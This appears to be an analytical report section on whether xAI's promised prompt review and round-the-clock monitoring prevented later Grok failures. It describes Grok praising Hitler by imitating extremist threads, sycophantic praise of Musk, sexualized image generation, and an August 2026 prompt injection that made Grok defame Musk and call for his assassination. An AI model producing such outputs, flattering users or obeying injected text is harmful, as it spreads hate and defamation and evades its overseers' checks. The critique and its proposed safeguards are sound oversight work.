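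The Summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) repeats the sentence almost word for word. By then "regularly" was wrong too. The same entry dates the last update to December 2025, about six months before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. If GitHub's date is right, the last update was slightly earlier still. The institute probably carried the old description forward and added a date without reconsidering the wording. The description didn't help xAI much. The graders gave the company a D for information sharing, a category in which this is one of ten indicators.

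Both 2025 sheets also misdate the censorship of answers about Musk and Trump to February 2024, a year too early. The July sheet, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), cites a Fortune article whose web address contains the correct date, 24 February 2025. The 2026 index corrects the year. The July sheet also credits xAI with a quick apology for the "white genocide" replies, but the company's statement contained no apology.

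## Did stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring prevent or catch later failures?

xAI's promises of stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring did not prevent a worse failure less than eight weeks later. On 8 July 2025, the Grok bot posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, and xAI did not switch it off until 16 hours after the update that caused the posts.

It is harder to say whether xAI broke its promises of stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring or kept them without much effect. Anyone could check the GitHub repository to see whether xAI was publishing prompts, but the company offered no comparable way to check its review or monitoring. xAI is not known to have said publicly who must approve a prompt change, how many people are on the monitoring team or how fast they should react.

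### What xAI has disclosed

xAI's safety frameworks are policy documents that describe the risks of its models and its controls against them. The version of 20 August 2025 states that xAI "monitors public interaction with Grok" on X and responds rapidly to risks (xAI, 2025). It also treats the public as part of this monitoring, since people on X can see Grok's answers and comment on them.

By December, xAI (2025) was assigning "risk owners" to watch for critical incidents using internal alarms and public comments on X. After an incident, the company "may perform a post-mortem". In June 2026, xAI (2026) added reports from employees and users to the list of warning signs. Neither version contains anything about a round-the-clock team or about who may change a prompt.

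xAI's silence about prompts is odd, because it lists system prompts among its safeguards. It uses them to tell its models to refuse dangerous requests, so anyone who could edit them without approval could remove that protection. The June 2026 framework does cover "insider threats", but the security measures it describes are meant to protect the model's weights and users' data. The frameworks also deal mainly with catastrophes such as biological attacks, and a bot that posts propaganda may not count as a critical incident.

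Other evidence is thin. An unofficial copy of an xAI security page mentions written standards for "change management" (procedures for altering software), but these may not cover prompts. xAI's job advertisement for a *Sr. Analyst, Safety Operations (Child Safety)* shows that the company has recruited safety staff in Bastrop, Texas, but not that anyone there monitors Grok's replies at night. Nolan (2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who led research and safety, left in February 2026. His departure reveals little about the people doing the daily monitoring.

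SpaceX also had to describe Grok's risks to investors when it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026. Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters quote a passage about regulators' inquiries into sexualized images, and Gizmodo quotes one warning that some Grok features could produce "misinformation or deceptive outputs". According to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), the company had reserved over $500 million for possible litigation losses. These passages describe the risks that Grok's failures pose to SpaceX but not how xAI tries to prevent them.

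### The antisemitic replies of July 2025

The July failure is the best test of both promises, because xAI explained it in detail. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of the explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated software that prepares the bot's input, and the update added a set of retired instructions to that input. The next day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes making Nazi references unprompted. xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m.

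xAI blamed three instructions to Grok. One, which was missing from GitHub, was about offending the politically correct. Another told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging. The last two encouraged Grok to imitate, so under an extremist post, the reply that best matched the tone was an extremist one. Each such reply then became part of the thread that Grok would imitate next.

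Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This fits the instructions about tone but doesn't explain the unprovoked replies. Gizmodo instead links the failure to an update meant to correct what Musk called a "center-left bias". The published prompt at the time did include the lines about biased media that xAI had added on 6 July. xAI's tests pointed to other lines, but outsiders could not repeat those tests without access to the model and the faulty software.

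xAI apologized on the night of 11 to 12 July: "we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced". This was a better response than in May, but the company also called the failure an isolated incident, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. That is hard to accept, since it was the third time in five months that a few lines in Grok's instructions had caused a scandal.

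### Had anyone reviewed the July update?

xAI didn't say. It wrote that it normally evaluates and tests changes to the bot before releasing them, and it didn't call this update unauthorized. So the update probably went through the usual process, and whoever approved it missed the problem.

A reviewer could easily have missed the return of the retired instructions. Reviewers normally see the lines of code that a colleague has changed, not every line that the change will bring back into use. If the retired instructions were still stored in xAI's software, a small edit could have reactivated them without the reviewer seeing the sentence about political correctness. xAI had promised that employees couldn't "modify the prompt without review". It may have kept that promise for the prompt file while the text that Grok received changed without anyone reading it.

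A better check would be for software to assemble the full instructions for a few sample posts before each release, compare them with the last approved version and stop the release if they differed. This would have caught the July lines whichever part of the system they came from. It would also catch a political instruction that an employee hid outside the published file.

Testing the bot on hostile threads might also have caught the July failure. xAI did this afterwards, when it simulated the posts that had triggered the failure. Either nobody had run such tests on the July update, or the tests had not included threads of that kind. xAI then announced additional monitoring tools and pre-release checks. It had already promised "additional checks and measures" in May.

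### Did the monitoring team catch it?

xAI wrote in its technical account that it "observed undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July and started investigating immediately. Its first statement gave a different impression. CBS News quotes the company as having acted "since being made aware of the content", which sounds as if somebody outside had raised the alarm. Both could be true if staff learned of the replies from users' complaints. xAI also wrote that technical staff monitor the bot and that feedback from users is a significant help, but it didn't mention the round-the-clock team.

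The update went live late in the evening in California, and a round-the-clock monitoring team is meant to cover the night. xAI has not published the time of Grok's first offensive reply, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the team noticed the problem. If the replies began overnight, the team missed them for hours, but it may have noticed them quickly if they began in the morning.

Even if xAI noticed the problem as late as noon, it left the bot running for more than three hours afterwards. xAI needed experiments to find the responsible lines, but it could have switched the bot off without knowing the cause. Despite the promise to "respond faster", the July incident was no shorter than the May fault, which had lasted at least seven hours and perhaps twelve and a half.

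In its first statement, xAI also said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it. An automatic filter of this kind can check every reply in the seconds before it appears, which no human team can do. PolitiFact (2025) asked the company what it was doing about hate speech and got no response. Fortune (2025) points out that xAI then released Grok 4 on 9 July without the safety report that leading AI companies usually publish with a new model. xAI could have used such a report to explain what had gone wrong with the checks.

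The framework that xAI updated in August understates the July failure. In it, the company lists sycophancy, or excessive eagerness to please, as a tendency to watch for, but says its models do not show high levels of such tendencies in real use. Six weeks earlier, Musk had described Grok as "too eager to please and be manipulated".

### The praise of Musk in November 2025

For about a day in November 2025, the bot on X ranked Musk above famous athletes and comedians, and the answers became notorious as users shared them. Musk said people had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts, but the private chatbot gave more ordinary answers, which suggests that something about the bot on X was also at fault.

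If somebody added an unpublished line favoring Musk to the prompt, review failed much as it did in February. Nobody has shown that this happened, and if training caused the answers, a rule about prompt changes would not have stopped them. The incident counts somewhat against the monitoring, because the answers were public, conspicuous and embarrassing to Musk, yet they continued for about a day.

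### The sexualized images of winter 2025 to 2026

Grok's next scandal, which did far more harm, began in December 2025, when xAI made its image generation and editing tools available to all Grok users on X. People used them to make realistic sexualized pictures of others without their consent, and researchers warned that some appeared to show children. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, Associated Press, 2026) describes the backlash in January, when Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans.

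xAI's first restriction came on 9 January 2026, at least nine days after the tools had reached everyone. It stopped users who didn't pay from making or editing images with Grok on X, but paying users could continue. X announced further limits on editing pictures of real people that month. On 16 January, California's attorney general was still demanding that xAI stop the creation of such images, according to *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026).

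The lines that critics blamed, such as the instruction to "assume good intent", had been in the published prompt since November, and xAI had presumably approved them, so this was not a failure to review a prompt change. A second reviewer can catch mistakes and unauthorized edits, but can't guard against a policy that the company has chosen.

The episode was still a fair test of monitoring, because many of the images appeared in public replies on X, which xAI owned, and xAI's staff could see them without waiting for a complaint. Either the staff did not recognize the pattern, or they recognized it and the company took more than a week to act.

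### What the states allege

New Mexico made an accusation of that second kind when it sued Musk, xAI and related companies on 1 December 2026 in a state court in Santa Fe. The state alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the company and Musk that Grok was prone to producing such material, and that management dismissed or ignored them, according to Faisal's *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegation. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's press release doesn't date the warnings. The dates matter because warnings before December 2025 would mean that xAI released the tools knowing the danger.

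If the allegation is true, hiring more people to watch Grok would not have helped much, because staff had already found the problem and nobody with the authority to switch the feature off was willing to do so.

Virginia and Oregon had filed similar suits on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Rankin reports that both rely heavily on journalists' investigations. Virginia argues that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", and quotes xAI's published prompts to support this. It also alleges that the companies were slow to deal with "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's restrictions, even when users traded them openly. Virginia complains that the restriction to paying users "simply made that generation profitable".

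In its answer to those two suits, the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent". It said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image tool. It also said it takes action against their accounts and notifies the police. The company gave this answer before New Mexico sued, so it doesn't address the staff warnings alleged in that suit. Its claim to have acted promptly is doubtful, because at least nine days passed before the first restriction and California made its demand a week after that.

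### The provoked replies of August 2026

In August 2026, users got Grok on X to repeat inflammatory text from their profiles. It falsely accused Musk of viewing child sexual abuse material and called for his assassination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). The "prompt-injection glitch" explanation comes from Grok's own output, which is weak evidence, but it fits what the users did.

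This failure didn't require anyone at xAI to change an instruction, so it doesn't test xAI's promise to review such changes. It does show that the weakness Rehberger described in December 2024 still existed 20 months later. No developer has completely solved this problem, but a filter on outgoing replies could have stopped a call for someone's murder, and xAI had announced a filter for hate speech after the July failure.

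### What can be said in xAI's defense

The promised review was specifically meant to stop an employee from secretly giving Grok a political instruction, and no such case is known since May 2025. People regularly extract and share Grok's prompts, so someone would probably have found a line as crude as the one in February. This is some evidence that the review works, but not strong evidence, because users discovered the May change only through its absurd side effects. A well-written instruction that affected only relevant questions would be much harder to notice.

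xAI also never claimed that monitoring would prevent failures. It promised a team for the cases in which "all other measures fail", so the existence of a scandal doesn't prove that it broke its word. The team also has a difficult job. Staff can't read every reply before it appears, and a single offensive answer is easy to miss among so many.

But the worst failures were repeated across many replies. In May Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" under unrelated posts, and in July it kept praising Hitler. Even a simple program that counts unusual words in Grok's replies could have detected either pattern and alerted a person on duty. A team working around the clock should then be able to pause the bot within an hour. xAI could show this by publishing, after each incident, the times when the first bad reply appeared, when staff noticed the problem and when they stopped it. For the July incident,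 xAI gave an exact time only for when staff stopped it.
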